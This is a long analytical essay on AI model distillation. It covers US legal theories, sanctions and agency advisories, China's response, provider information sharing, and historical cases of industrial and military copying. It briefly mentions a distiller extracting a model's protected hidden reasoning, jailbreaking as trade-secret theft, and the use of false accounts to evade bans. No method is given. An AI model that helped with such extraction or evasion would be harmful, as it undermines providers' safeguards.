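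Later events have weakened his argument. In July 2026 he wrote that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic has since introduced its October defences against this kind of extraction. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its own models and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. If these accounts are right, the copiers took something the providers had deliberately hidden, which is much closer to a secret than an ordinary answer is.

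No court seems to have ruled on that argument. Sokhansanj mentions one lawsuit that treated jailbreaking a model as theft of trade secrets, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

Hiring a rival's staff has led to a clearer result. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over confidential information that former employees had allegedly brought with them. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed the suit, without allowing xAI to amend its complaint again, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A company that hires from a rival is therefore fairly safe unless the rival can point to something more specific than the hiring.

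### False accounts and stolen weights

Sokhansanj thinks the most promising charge against the large distillation campaigns is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law to cover entering a part of a computer system that is closed to the user, but not using an open part for a bad purpose. A developer that trains on answers from its own legitimate account has therefore probably broken a contract without committing a computer crime.

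A developer that returns under false names after the provider has banned it faces more legal risk. Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the defendants used other people's credentials to get protected records from a public state website. An appeals court upheld their convictions.

Most of the suspects in the 2026 campaigns, however, are in China, where American prosecutors could hardly enforce an indictment. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets litigator, told The New York Times that addressing such conduct through a US court would be "very challenging" (Beck Reed Riden, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). An American company would face a greater legal risk, even if it distilled on a much smaller scale.

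Most of these doubts don't apply to stealing a model's weights. The thief has to break into a system or misuse an insider's access, and companies guard their weights closely enough to have a strong trade-secret claim. Copyright might still not help them, because a court could regard weights as purely functional, in Henderson and Lemley's view.

### Musk's testimony

Sokhansanj reports that Musk, testifying in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026, acknowledged that the American developer xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. Musk added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

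His admission about xAI is credible because it was against his interest. His remark about other companies was a convenient excuse, and it does not show how much they copy or whether they use false accounts. In September, American security agencies listed xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies had distilled, so xAI seems to have both distilled other companies' models and had its own distilled.

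### Washington's warnings

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes the three steps that began the US government's public campaign. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The next day Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, issued a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American systems. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

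Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, develop good practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against the foreign companies. Uren made fun of the last promise because it committed the government only to exploring measures.

The bill would create a process for imposing penalties, but the government could still decide against them. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, officials would have to complete a first assessment identifying the companies responsible, whose names would go on a public list. A committee would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American exporters need a licence to supply companies on the Entity List. The bill would also allow the president to freeze the companies' property, but would not require it.

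According to Uren, Reuters reported in mid-June that the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid worsening its quarrel with Beijing. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies' covert, industrial-scale distillation became theft of intellectual property. Existing law is unclear about when that happens, so his warning left the government wide discretion not to act.

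On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (ExecutiveGov, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, a claim much stronger than the public evidence supports. They also advised American providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

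Congress moved more slowly. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that two House members introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. The bill would have NIST work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the April bill.

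By early December 2026 the government does not appear to have imposed any sanction specifically for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that the government had put no company on the Entity List for that reason by mid-October. On 17 November, when Reuters asked about distillation, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's from July. The overseas computing rule that took effect two days later hurts some of the same companies, but it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil.

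Even an Entity List designation might not stop a copier. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic says Z.ai was distilling Claude about eighteen months later. Just Security points out that listed companies have obtained American chips through intermediaries and that some have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. Freezing a company's assets would do more damage, because it would also affect payments, hosting and licences. American firms that had built products on the company's open-weight models could then face legal trouble too, even though they had copied nothing.

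### Beijing's position

China's Commerce Ministry answered the September advisory the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of using state power to protect a monopoly. It also threatened to "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the statement.

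The ministry's charge of double standards is partly fair, because American developers do learn from Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did. But the licences usually allow this, and developers don't need false accounts to download open weights. The ministry has a better case in its objection to terms that exclude whole countries. The grey market Uren describes serves Chinese professors, students and hobbyists as well as distillers, because all of them have to hide where they are to use Claude. A false identity is therefore weak evidence that the user is copying the model.

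In private, Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible. According to an American official quoted by Reuters, they said at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitment. One of Reuters' sources also said that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. Perhaps the threat of sanctions has made the developers more careful, though they may only want to know how much they can do without being punished.

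American AI companies sell little in China, so Beijing could not hurt them much directly. Just Security considers export controls on critical minerals the more serious danger. China has used them before, and the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths. Punishing a copier could therefore hurt manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI, which may help explain the administration's hesitation in June.

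### Sharing information between rivals

Providers can make copying harder without waiting for a court or a government. In April 2026, The Straits Times reported in *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect unauthorised distillation. They coordinate partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three belong.

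Each provider sees only the requests that reach its own models. A copier can spread its work over several providers, or move to another when one blocks its requests, as Z.ai reportedly did. If providers compare suspicious payment details, network addresses and request patterns, a copier caught by one may soon lose access to the others.

Antitrust law limits this cooperation because the companies are competitors. Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little about distillation because they did not know what the existing guidance allowed. According to Just Security, exchanges of narrow security information would probably be lawful, but cautious company lawyers will slow them down until the government issues clearer guidance, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014. Some of this caution seems healthy. Three companies that share a list of fraudulent accounts are protecting themselves,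 but if they agreed on which competitors to refuse as customers, they could shut out a lawful rival.

### Who copied first?

Many people have little sympathy for the companies that complain about distillation, because those companies trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors and publishers over pirated books. A judge had found that it downloaded more than seven million of them, according to Business Standard's *Sony Music, Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over copyright infringement*. When Anthropic made its accusations in February, Musk called it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

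Defenders of the companies reply that the copiers used deception and that the copies lack the original safeguards. Just Security adds that authors can sue an American company in an American court, whereas American companies have little hope of recovering anything from a laboratory in China. It also argues that keeping the copied abilities away from China's military gives the government its own reason to act, however the companies obtained their data.

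The argument from deception is weaker than it looks. In the books case, the court distinguished between training on copyrighted books and acquiring them illegally, and Anthropic's legal trouble came largely from the piracy. Under a similar distinction, a distiller could be faulted for using false accounts without being faulted for distillation. Even then, both sides obtained at least some of their material improperly, and Reddit's accusations against Anthropic closely resemble Anthropic's against the Chinese developers. The argument from safeguards does not depend on whether either side acted properly, since a dangerous model without safeguards is a problem whoever made it. But it supports requiring copiers to do safety work more than it supports forbidding them to copy.

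Penalties could also fall on people they weren't meant to punish. Lambert warns in *The Distillation Panic* (May 2026) that loose terminology would harm legitimate research. The word "distillation" covers both a campaign with thousands of false accounts and a university team that trains a small model on a large one's answers. Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Henderson and Lemley worry that providers' terms of use already discourage honest research, and they would rather have legislators than AI companies decide which uses of AI are harmful.

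## What have companies gained and lost by copying rivals?

In other industries, copying a rival's product has usually cost less than inventing it, and many companies that came to dominate a market entered it years after a competitor. But many copies failed, often for reasons unrelated to the law.

### Two-thirds of the price

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes the first study to measure the cost of imitation, which he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States, choosing the firms and products more or less at random. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what an imitator would have to spend.

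The researchers counted everything a legal imitator would pay for, including research, prototypes, factory equipment, the start of production and marketing, and getting around any patent. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, it cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much. For about one in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent disclosed, gained from years of work on related products.

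An imitator saves mainly on research. If a product costs $100 million to develop and launch, including $40 million for research, a copier that skips all the research still pays $60 million. If research is only $10 million of the total, it pays $90 million. Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* confirms that research's share of the innovator's costs explains much of the variation between products in how much imitators save.

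Patents did surprisingly little to hinder imitation. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The median patent raised the cost of imitation by 11%, with medians of about 30% for prescription drugs and 7% for electronics and machinery. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the innovators would have had to publish information they were keeping secret.

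Mansfield's sample is small and more than 40 years old. It also leaves out companies that tried to imitate a product and gave up, so the average cost per successful copy, including failed attempts, must have been higher than 65% of the original's cost. Meta's copy of GPT-3 was much cheaper than Mansfield's average, at about an eighth of the original's cost, partly because Meta had newer chips, but it took 85% as long.

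### Do pioneers lose?

Copying would still be a poor strategy if the first company to enter a market kept it. Studies from the 1980s suggested that it did, with pioneers holding about 30% of their markets on average. But those studies used databases of surviving businesses, and in one of them 52% of the businesses called themselves pioneers.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used old magazines and books to find out who had really sold each product first. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from sewing machines to video games, and could analyse the pioneer in detail in 36 of those categories. They compared the pioneers with "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when sales first began to grow quickly.

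| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Brand had left the market | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Current market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Pioneers did worst in durable goods such as video recorders, where 67% failed, compared with 28% in goods such as soft drinks. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change.

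The table makes following look better than it is, because an early leader is by definition a company that had already succeeded. A fair comparison would include every follower, including those that failed. In the study, which had about ten brands per category, the pioneer led 11% of the time and a follower led the other 89%. Each of the nine followers therefore had, on average, roughly a 10% chance of leading, about the same as the pioneer.

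The study also measured market share rather than profit, and a pioneer that made good profits for five years before leaving may have been happy with the result. Still, the study shows that being second was no great handicap. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how some late entrants won without faithfully copying the pioneer. Nestlé's Taster's Choice found a better position in the freeze-dried coffee market than Maxim, the pioneer, and Gillette overtook the first safety razor by continuing to innovate.

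### Wrong together

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts the many theories of business imitation into two groups. In one, a company copies a rival because it thinks the rival knows something it doesn't. In the other, it copies to keep up with the rival or to stop competition from getting fiercer. A company with the second kind of motive may copy an idea it doubts is any good, because it could lose its customers if the rival succeeds alone. If the idea fails, both companies suffer.

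Each company can reasonably infer that a rival knows something, but this inference can mislead all of them. Suppose AI developers choose one after another between two training methods. Each developer runs its own experiments, which favor the better method 70% of the time, and can see what earlier developers chose but not their experimental results.

If the first two developers choose the same method, the third should choose it too, even if its own experiments favour the other, because two results outweigh one. Its choice then tells the fourth developer nothing new, so the fourth does the same, and so does everyone after it. The first two are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both right 49% of the time. If they disagree, their results cancel out and the next two developers start afresh. The chance that the herd settles on the worse method is therefore

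$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.49}\approx 0.16$$

If 21 developers pooled their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time. Developers who copy one another do much worse because nearly all of their experimental results go unused.

Something similar may have happened after GPT-3. OpenAI's 2020 research suggested that developers with more computing power should use most of it to make models larger, rather than to train them on more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. DeepMind then built Gopher with 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia built a model with 530 billion, each trained on roughly as much text as GPT-3 or less. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and the amount of training text should grow together.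 Their model Chinchilla, with only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, beat Gopher using about the same amount of computing.

The developers were only partly herding, since they could read OpenAI's experiments and had run some of their own. But several rich companies made the same expensive mistake, and they found out only because one of them repeated the research.

### The losers who took the same risk

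A company that studies a successful rival sees what the rival did, but rarely sees the companies that did the same thing and failed. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, calls this the undersampling of failure. He tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, but nobody thinks this is why they succeeded (Krakovsky, 2004).

Looking only at surviving companies is especially misleading when judging risky strategies. Suppose 100 cautious companies each end up worth $1 billion, while half of 100 bold ones end up worth $2 billion each and the other half go bankrupt. The average outcome is the same for both groups. But an observer who arrives a few years later finds 50 bold companies, each worth twice as much as any of the 100 cautious ones, and concludes that boldness pays. Denrell adds that people call the same behaviour visionary if it worked and reckless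 if it did not.

AI developers publish the training run that worked and say little about the ones they abandoned, so a lagging developer that copies a leader's huge bet on one method may be copying a choice that succeeded by luck. The developer can test a copied technique by training two small models that differ only in that technique. Managers usually can't do the equivalent, because they can't run the same company twice. These tests take chips and time, and they don't always predict what happens at full scale, but they give the copier some evidence of its own instead of a guess about why the rival succeeded.

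### Nineteen right out of twenty

Suppose a rival's success depends on 20 choices, and a copier gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that it gets all of them right is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

This may not matter much. On average the copier still gets 19 choices right, and if each choice contributes separately to the result, it keeps about 95% of the benefit.

Copying a rival's strategy becomes risky when the choices in it depend on each other. *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) models strategies that vary in how many choices they involve and how much those choices interact. The model leaves out other obstacles to imitation, such as scarce resources and retaliation by the leader, so that complexity is the leader's only protection. In the model, companies that tried to copy the leader's whole strategy did much worse if they made small errors.

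A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose the benefit of each choice depends on that choice and *k* others, and the copier has an independent 95% chance of copying each one correctly. The copier gets a choice's full benefit only if it copies all *k* + 1 correctly, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power *k* + 1.

| Other choices that each one depends on | Benefits the copier gets in full, on average |
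|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 9 | 60% |
| 19 | 36% |

The copier may still get something from the rest, but perhaps no more than it would have got by choosing at random.

An imitator could try to repair its copy. But with two options for each of 20 choices, there are about a million combinations, and Rivkin proves that finding the best one becomes intractable as strategies grow more complex. A shortcut is to change one thing at a time and keep whatever helps. This often ends at what he calls a local peak, where any one change makes things worse, although two changes together would help. In AI training, for example, adjusting the weights in larger steps can make training unstable, and averaging over more examples before each step can waste computing, but the two changes often work well together.

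The DAPO team's experience with DeepSeek's recipe is somewhat more encouraging. Its score kept rising as it added one fix after another, so at least that recipe did not have the kind of traps that Rivkin's model predicts for highly complex strategies. (A published list of fixes would naturally leave out the attempts that led nowhere.)

The parts of a strategy also fit some copiers better than others. *When mimicry leads to divergence* (Balachandran and Clement, 2025) argues that this is why companies imitating the same competitor often copy different components. For instance, a developer with few chips may have no use for a method that works only with very large training runs.

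*Reproducing Knowledge*, a study of simulated companies, finds that the originator of a strategy has the largest advantage over imitators when the strategy is moderately complex. The originator can then repeat its success because it has information that imitators lack. Very simple strategies are easy for anyone to copy, and even the originator has trouble repeating very complex ones. Anthropic was in the originator's position when it distilled its own Opus model into Sonnet.

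Distilling a rival's answers avoids part of Rivkin's problem, because the distiller doesn't have to reproduce the rival's 20 choices. But it still has to combine those answers with its own base model and reinforcement learning, which involves interdependent choices that the rival hasn't made for it.

### A copier has to do research too

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a company can use outside knowledge only if it already knows something about the subject. They defined absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of new information, absorb it and apply it commercially. A company builds this ability largely through its own research, which therefore both produces discoveries and helps the company understand other people's.

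Their model, without the term for knowledge from outside the industry, is

$$z = M + \gamma\,\theta R$$

Here z is the technical knowledge a company gains, M is its own research, and R is its rivals' research. A fraction θ of the rivals' research leaks, and the company can use a fraction γ of what leaks. γ rises with M, so a company that does more of its own research can use a larger share of what leaks.

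Suppose rivals do 100 units of research and half of it leaks out. A company that does ten units of its own and can use 60% of the leak gains 10 + 30 = 40 units of knowledge. It then decides that copying is cheaper and cuts its own research to five units. If its ability to use the leak falls to 30% as a result, it gains only 5 + 15 = 20 units, so it has lost 20 units of knowledge by cutting five units of research. These numbers are invented, and the cut might have been sensible if the company's ability to use the leak had fallen less.

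Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice what it is missing. By then its staff may not know enough to judge a rival's new method. DeepMind, by contrast, used its existing expertise to overtake GPT-3 within months.

How a company copies affects what it learns. *Reconceptualizing imitation* (2023), a review of imitation research, suggests that imitation can lead to new abilities and innovation, and rejects the common assumption that it is easy and a habit of weak firms. Such gains are plausible for a team that rebuilds a rival's method and finds out why each part is there, as the DAPO team did. A company that collects millions of a rival model's answers and trains on them may learn how to filter data, but it learns much less about how to produce the next advance.

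### EMI and the CT scanner

EMI, a British company that made records and electronics, invented the CT scanner, which uses X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body. Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, calls it the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost its lead there, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1979, as EMI was losing the market. According to Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, GE Medical Systems won that market.

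Teece explains such reversals by complementary assets, his term for the other things a company needs to make money from an invention, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support. The scanner was more complicated than the equipment most hospitals were used to, so the seller had to train their staff and keep the machines running. EMI had little experience of this. GE already sold X-ray equipment to American hospitals and had the salespeople and technicians to support it. GE also improved the design with a wide, fan-shaped beam that produced an image in seconds, while EMI's first scanner had taken minutes.

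Patents could have given EMI time to build a sales and service organisation, but Teece points out that competitors can often invent around a patent at modest cost. If GE had needed ten years to copy the scanner, EMI might have kept the market despite its late start in selling medical equipment.

The case also illustrates Denrell's problem. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel list EMI with a dozen other cases in which innovators lost to followers. The list is useful for studying how innovators lose, but it includes no innovators that kept their markets, so a company cannot use it to estimate how likely a copy is to succeed.

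### Compaq and IBM's basic software

IBM released its personal computer in 1981, six years after MITS sold the first one. Teece notes that neither its architecture nor its components were considered advanced. IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both suppliers were free to sell to other computer makers. The main obstacle to copying the machine was the BIOS, the basic software that starts it and connects programs to the hardware. IBM had published the code in a technical manual, but copyright prevented competitors from reusing it.

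Compaq, founded in 1982, used what engineers call a clean room. One group studied IBM's BIOS and described what each part did. Another group, whose members had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new BIOS from the description. Because Compaq had copied the BIOS's functions without copying its code, it could legally sell a computer that behaved like IBM's.

The work reportedly cost about $1 million, and Compaq sold about $111 million worth of computers in its first year. Its machine ran nearly all the software written for IBM's and was portable, though heavy at 28 pounds.

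The most valuable complementary asset in this case was the software that other companies had written for IBM's computer, and compatibility let Compaq use all of it. Compatibility also limited IBM's response, since any change that stopped Compaq's machines from running the software could do the same to IBM customers' older machines. IBM introduced a new design for connecting components in 1987, but most of the industry ignored it. By then, Compaq had beaten IBM to selling a computer with Intel's new 386 processor.

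But a company that easily enters a market by copying should expect others to copy their way in too, and Compaq had no way to stop them. From 1984, a company called Phoenix sold its own clean-room BIOS to any manufacturer that wanted one. Prices fell as more companies made compatible computers, and much of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft, whose products every manufacturer needed.

### Google+ and Facebook

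Google launched Google+ in June 2011, when Facebook had about 750 million users. Google feared that people's time and advertisers' money would go to a network it couldn't search. In Lieberman and Asaba's terms, Google was mainly imitating to keep up with a rival.

Google+ was a capable copy of Facebook with some improvements. Its "circles" let people share a post with colleagues but not with relatives, and its group video calls were ahead of Facebook's. Google had excellent engineers, plenty of money and hundreds of millions of users, and it promoted the network through its other services. Many people signed up, but the measurement firm comScore estimated that the average user spent about three minutes on Google+ in January 2012, compared with more than seven hours on Facebook. When Google announced in October 2018 that it would close the consumer version, it said that 90% of visits lasted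 less than five seconds. It also disclosed a software flaw that might have exposed data from up to 500,000 accounts.

Google had many complementary assets, but Google+ lacked the most important one, its users' friends, which Google could not supply. If ten of a person's 100 Facebook friends had joined Google+, all 100 would still have been on Facebook, so even someone who preferred Google+ had a good reason to go back. By contrast, Google's photo service, which people could enjoy without their friends, did well after Google separated it from the network.

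Facebook was also a follower, and Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel list Friendster and MySpace among the rivals it beat. It started in 2004, when most people did not belong to any social network, and opened to one university at a time, so students who joined could quickly find most of their friends there. A late entrant can therefore overcome this kind of disadvantage, but doing so is much harder once nearly everyone has joined the same network.

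### Which of these conditions hold in AI?

These studies and cases suggest that copying works best when outsiders can learn enough about the product, copying saves much of the cost, and the copier already has whatever else it needs to sell the copy. Customers must also be able to switch, and the original must stay valuable long enough for the copy to catch up.

Outsiders can learn a lot about AI systems from papers, open weights and the models' answers. This makes imitation easier in some respects than in the industries Mansfield studied, and patents have hardly featured in the disputes so far. But closed developers keep the methods behind their models secret, so outsiders can copy many abilities more easily than those methods.

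The possible savings are also large. The final training run took only about a quarter of the computing budget for GPT-3 and for Meta's copy, so a developer that knew exactly what to do could in principle save up to three-quarters of that computing, although no real copier knows exactly what to do. A chemical company that copies a product, by contrast, still has to build the plant.

AI developers differ sharply in their complementary assets. Google, Meta and Alibaba have data centres and huge numbers of existing customers, so they are in a position like GE's when a smaller company invents something. A small developer that copies a leader did not invent the product and lacks the means to sell it widely, and it may not have enough chips to serve the customers it finds. It can publish the weights and let others run the model, but then it gives up much of the revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic now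 have large businesses too, so they are much harder to displace than EMI was.

Customers can switch AI models more easily than Facebook's users could switch social networks. A chatbot is still useful if one's friends prefer another, and a company that reaches a model through a programming interface may need to change only a few lines of code. Some developers, including DeepSeek, make this easier by accepting requests in the same format as OpenAI, much as Compaq's computers ran software written for IBM's. Switching still takes large companies some work, because they have to repeat their security checks and adjust instructions they wrote for the old model. Easy switching helps a copier attract customers, but it also lets them leave when somebody offers a cheaper copy.

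The fast pace of AI development is the worst condition for a company copying its rivals. IBM's standard remained useful for many years, so Compaq had plenty of time to profit from matching it. Among Golder and Tellis's post-war cases, the early leaders entered an average of five years after the pioneers and still won. In AI, the leader may release a better model while the copier is still training one to match the last. Many customers would still gladly buy last year's best model at a fifth of the price, so a developer that can run models cheaply could build a good business selling it. If that developer wants to lead, it will at some point have to release something before the company it has been copying, as Compaq did with the 386.

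## What happened to states that copied rival weapons and computers?

States that fear a rival's weapon can rarely quit the competition the way EMI left its market when it couldn't match its rivals, so they have copied weapons even when the copy was likely to arrive late or cost too much. Some of these cases also lasted long enough to show how copying affected the copier's own designers.

### 105,000 drawings

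The Soviet Tu-4 bomber is probably the best-known copied weapon. *Carbon Copy Bomber*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, calls it a "virtual carbon copy" of the American B-29, the most advanced bomber of its time, with pressurised cabins and remotely controlled guns. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. According to the same article, the Soviet designer Andrei Tupolev was designing a comparable aircraft, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. In June 1945 Stalin ordered him to copy the B-29 instead.

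Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart and drew every piece. The work involved 900 factories and research institutes and produced about 105,000 drawings. Even with the aircraft in hand, the engineers had to work out how to make it. American sheet aluminium came in fractions of an inch, for example, and Soviet mills rolled metal in millimetres, so the engineers had to choose new thicknesses part by part and check how each choice affected strength and weight. Factories also had to learn to produce alloys and other materials new to the country.

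The Soviet copy of the B-29 was less exact than commonly believed. The Soviet aircraft industry already had a suitable engine, descended from an older American design built under licence, so it did not need to copy the B-29's.

CBS News' *Piece By Piece* gives two years as the time the Soviet Union took to copy the B-29, which is right for the first flight of the copy, the Tu-4, in May 1947. The Tu-4 entered service in 1949, four years after Stalin's order and five years after the B-29 first saw combat. Soviet factories built 847. The Tu-4 could do roughly what a B-29 could, including dropping an atomic bomb, but it could not reach most of the United States and return.

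By then the design was already out of date. Boeing's B-47 jet bomber first flew only seven months after the Tu-4. In the Korean War, Soviet-built MiG-15 jet fighters shot down so many B-29s that the Americans stopped using them for daylight raids in late 1951. These losses showed that the Tu-4, as a copy of the B-29, would not survive against a modern opponent either.

The Tu-4 was useful as a weapon for only a few years. Its greater value was probably what the Soviet aircraft industry learned from building it. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the project with modernising the whole industry, down to the smallest parts supplier. Tupolev first developed the copy into larger bombers, ending with the Tu-85, which had nearly double the Tu-4's range. The government cancelled the Tu-85 in favour of his Tu-95, a much faster turboprop design that Russia still flies.

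### Fuchs's bomb and Khariton's

The first Soviet atomic bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was based on the design of the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945. Soviet physicists had ideas for a lighter and more powerful bomb, but Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who supervised it, wanted the design that had already worked. A failed test might have been very dangerous for the people involved.

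The Soviet Union took four years to build an atomic bomb after Stalin made it an urgent priority in August 1945. The American Manhattan Project, which started in 1942, had taken about three, so the copy took longer than the original even though the Soviets had the design. The bomb also needed plutonium, which Fuchs's papers could not supply. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, build a reactor, and learn to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. Its first production reactor did not start until June 1948. The historian David Holloway has estimated that espionage saved one or two years, which is a lot in an arms race but much less than one might expect from such a complete description.

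Soviet physicists still had to redo much of the science. Beria suspected that the intelligence might be false, so he had his scientists check it and also used it to check their work. Most of them did not know that spies had supplied part of what they were working out.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) draw on the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections to argue that documents are not enough to design a bomb, because the work depends on tacit knowledge. Even the physicists at Los Alamos had underestimated this. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to go there because designing the bomb would be too easy. According to a summary of the research in The Independent, the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering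 problems the physicists had not taken seriously.

Britain had the people as well as the documents, since some two dozen of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. It still took almost six years to test a bomb after deciding in January 1947 to build its own. A lack of tacit knowledge can't explain all of this delay, because Britain was also short of money and had to build its own reactors. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs for a bomb, and much of the list is industrial capacity: fissile material, processing plants, computing power, money, and somewhere to build and test.

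MacKenzie and Spinardi also conclude that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of what it had once known. Something like this has happened on a small scale. The United States made a classified warhead material called Fogbank in the 1980s, kept few records, and lost nearly all the staff who understood it. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), making it again took about ten years and cost more than $90 million.

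Copying the American bomb did little harm to Soviet design, because the physicists kept working on their own designs. In September 1951 they tested a bomb that was lighter than the copy and had nearly twice its explosive power. In August 1953 they tested a thermonuclear device based on an idea of Andrei Sakharov's. The copy had given the government a weapon it could rely on, while the designers who would make the next ones stayed together.

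### Computers that could run IBM's software

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a new family of computers on IBM's System/360, and its allies in Eastern Europe joined the project. The System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of machines of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers of the time came in many incompatible families, each short of software.

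Soviet bloc engineers worked from IBM's manuals, unlicensed software and a few IBM machines that had reached the region. They mostly designed their own circuits and reproduced the features that programs rely on, such as the machine's instruction set. Compaq later did much the same with IBM's basic software, but its customers paid for the programs they ran, while the Soviet bloc used programs without paying for them.

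That software was the main attraction. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, estimated that it took about 5,000 person-years. A country with too few programmers could adapt OS/360 instead of writing its own system, and would also get a huge number of programs that IBM's customers had written.

The first Soviet copy of IBM's System/360, the ES-1020, went into production in 1972, seven years after IBM delivered the first original. IBM had begun shipping the successor, System/370, in 1971. The Soviet bloc then copied System/370 and, in the 1980s, American minicomputers and IBM's personal computer.

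The decision to copy IBM ended several Soviet designs, including the Ural and Minsk families, whose designers had to work on the new machines or leave. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, the best Soviet scientific computer of the 1960s, opposed it. He and others preferred to cooperate with the British company ICL, which might have taught Soviet engineers directly.

People who worked on Soviet computers still disagree about whether the decision caused the country's lasting lag. Boris Malinovsky, an engineer who became a historian of Soviet computing, thought it wasted a strong school of design. Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, who led the new computer family for many years, defended it, arguing that Soviet industry needed compatible machines with plenty of software and had no realistic way to get them on its own.

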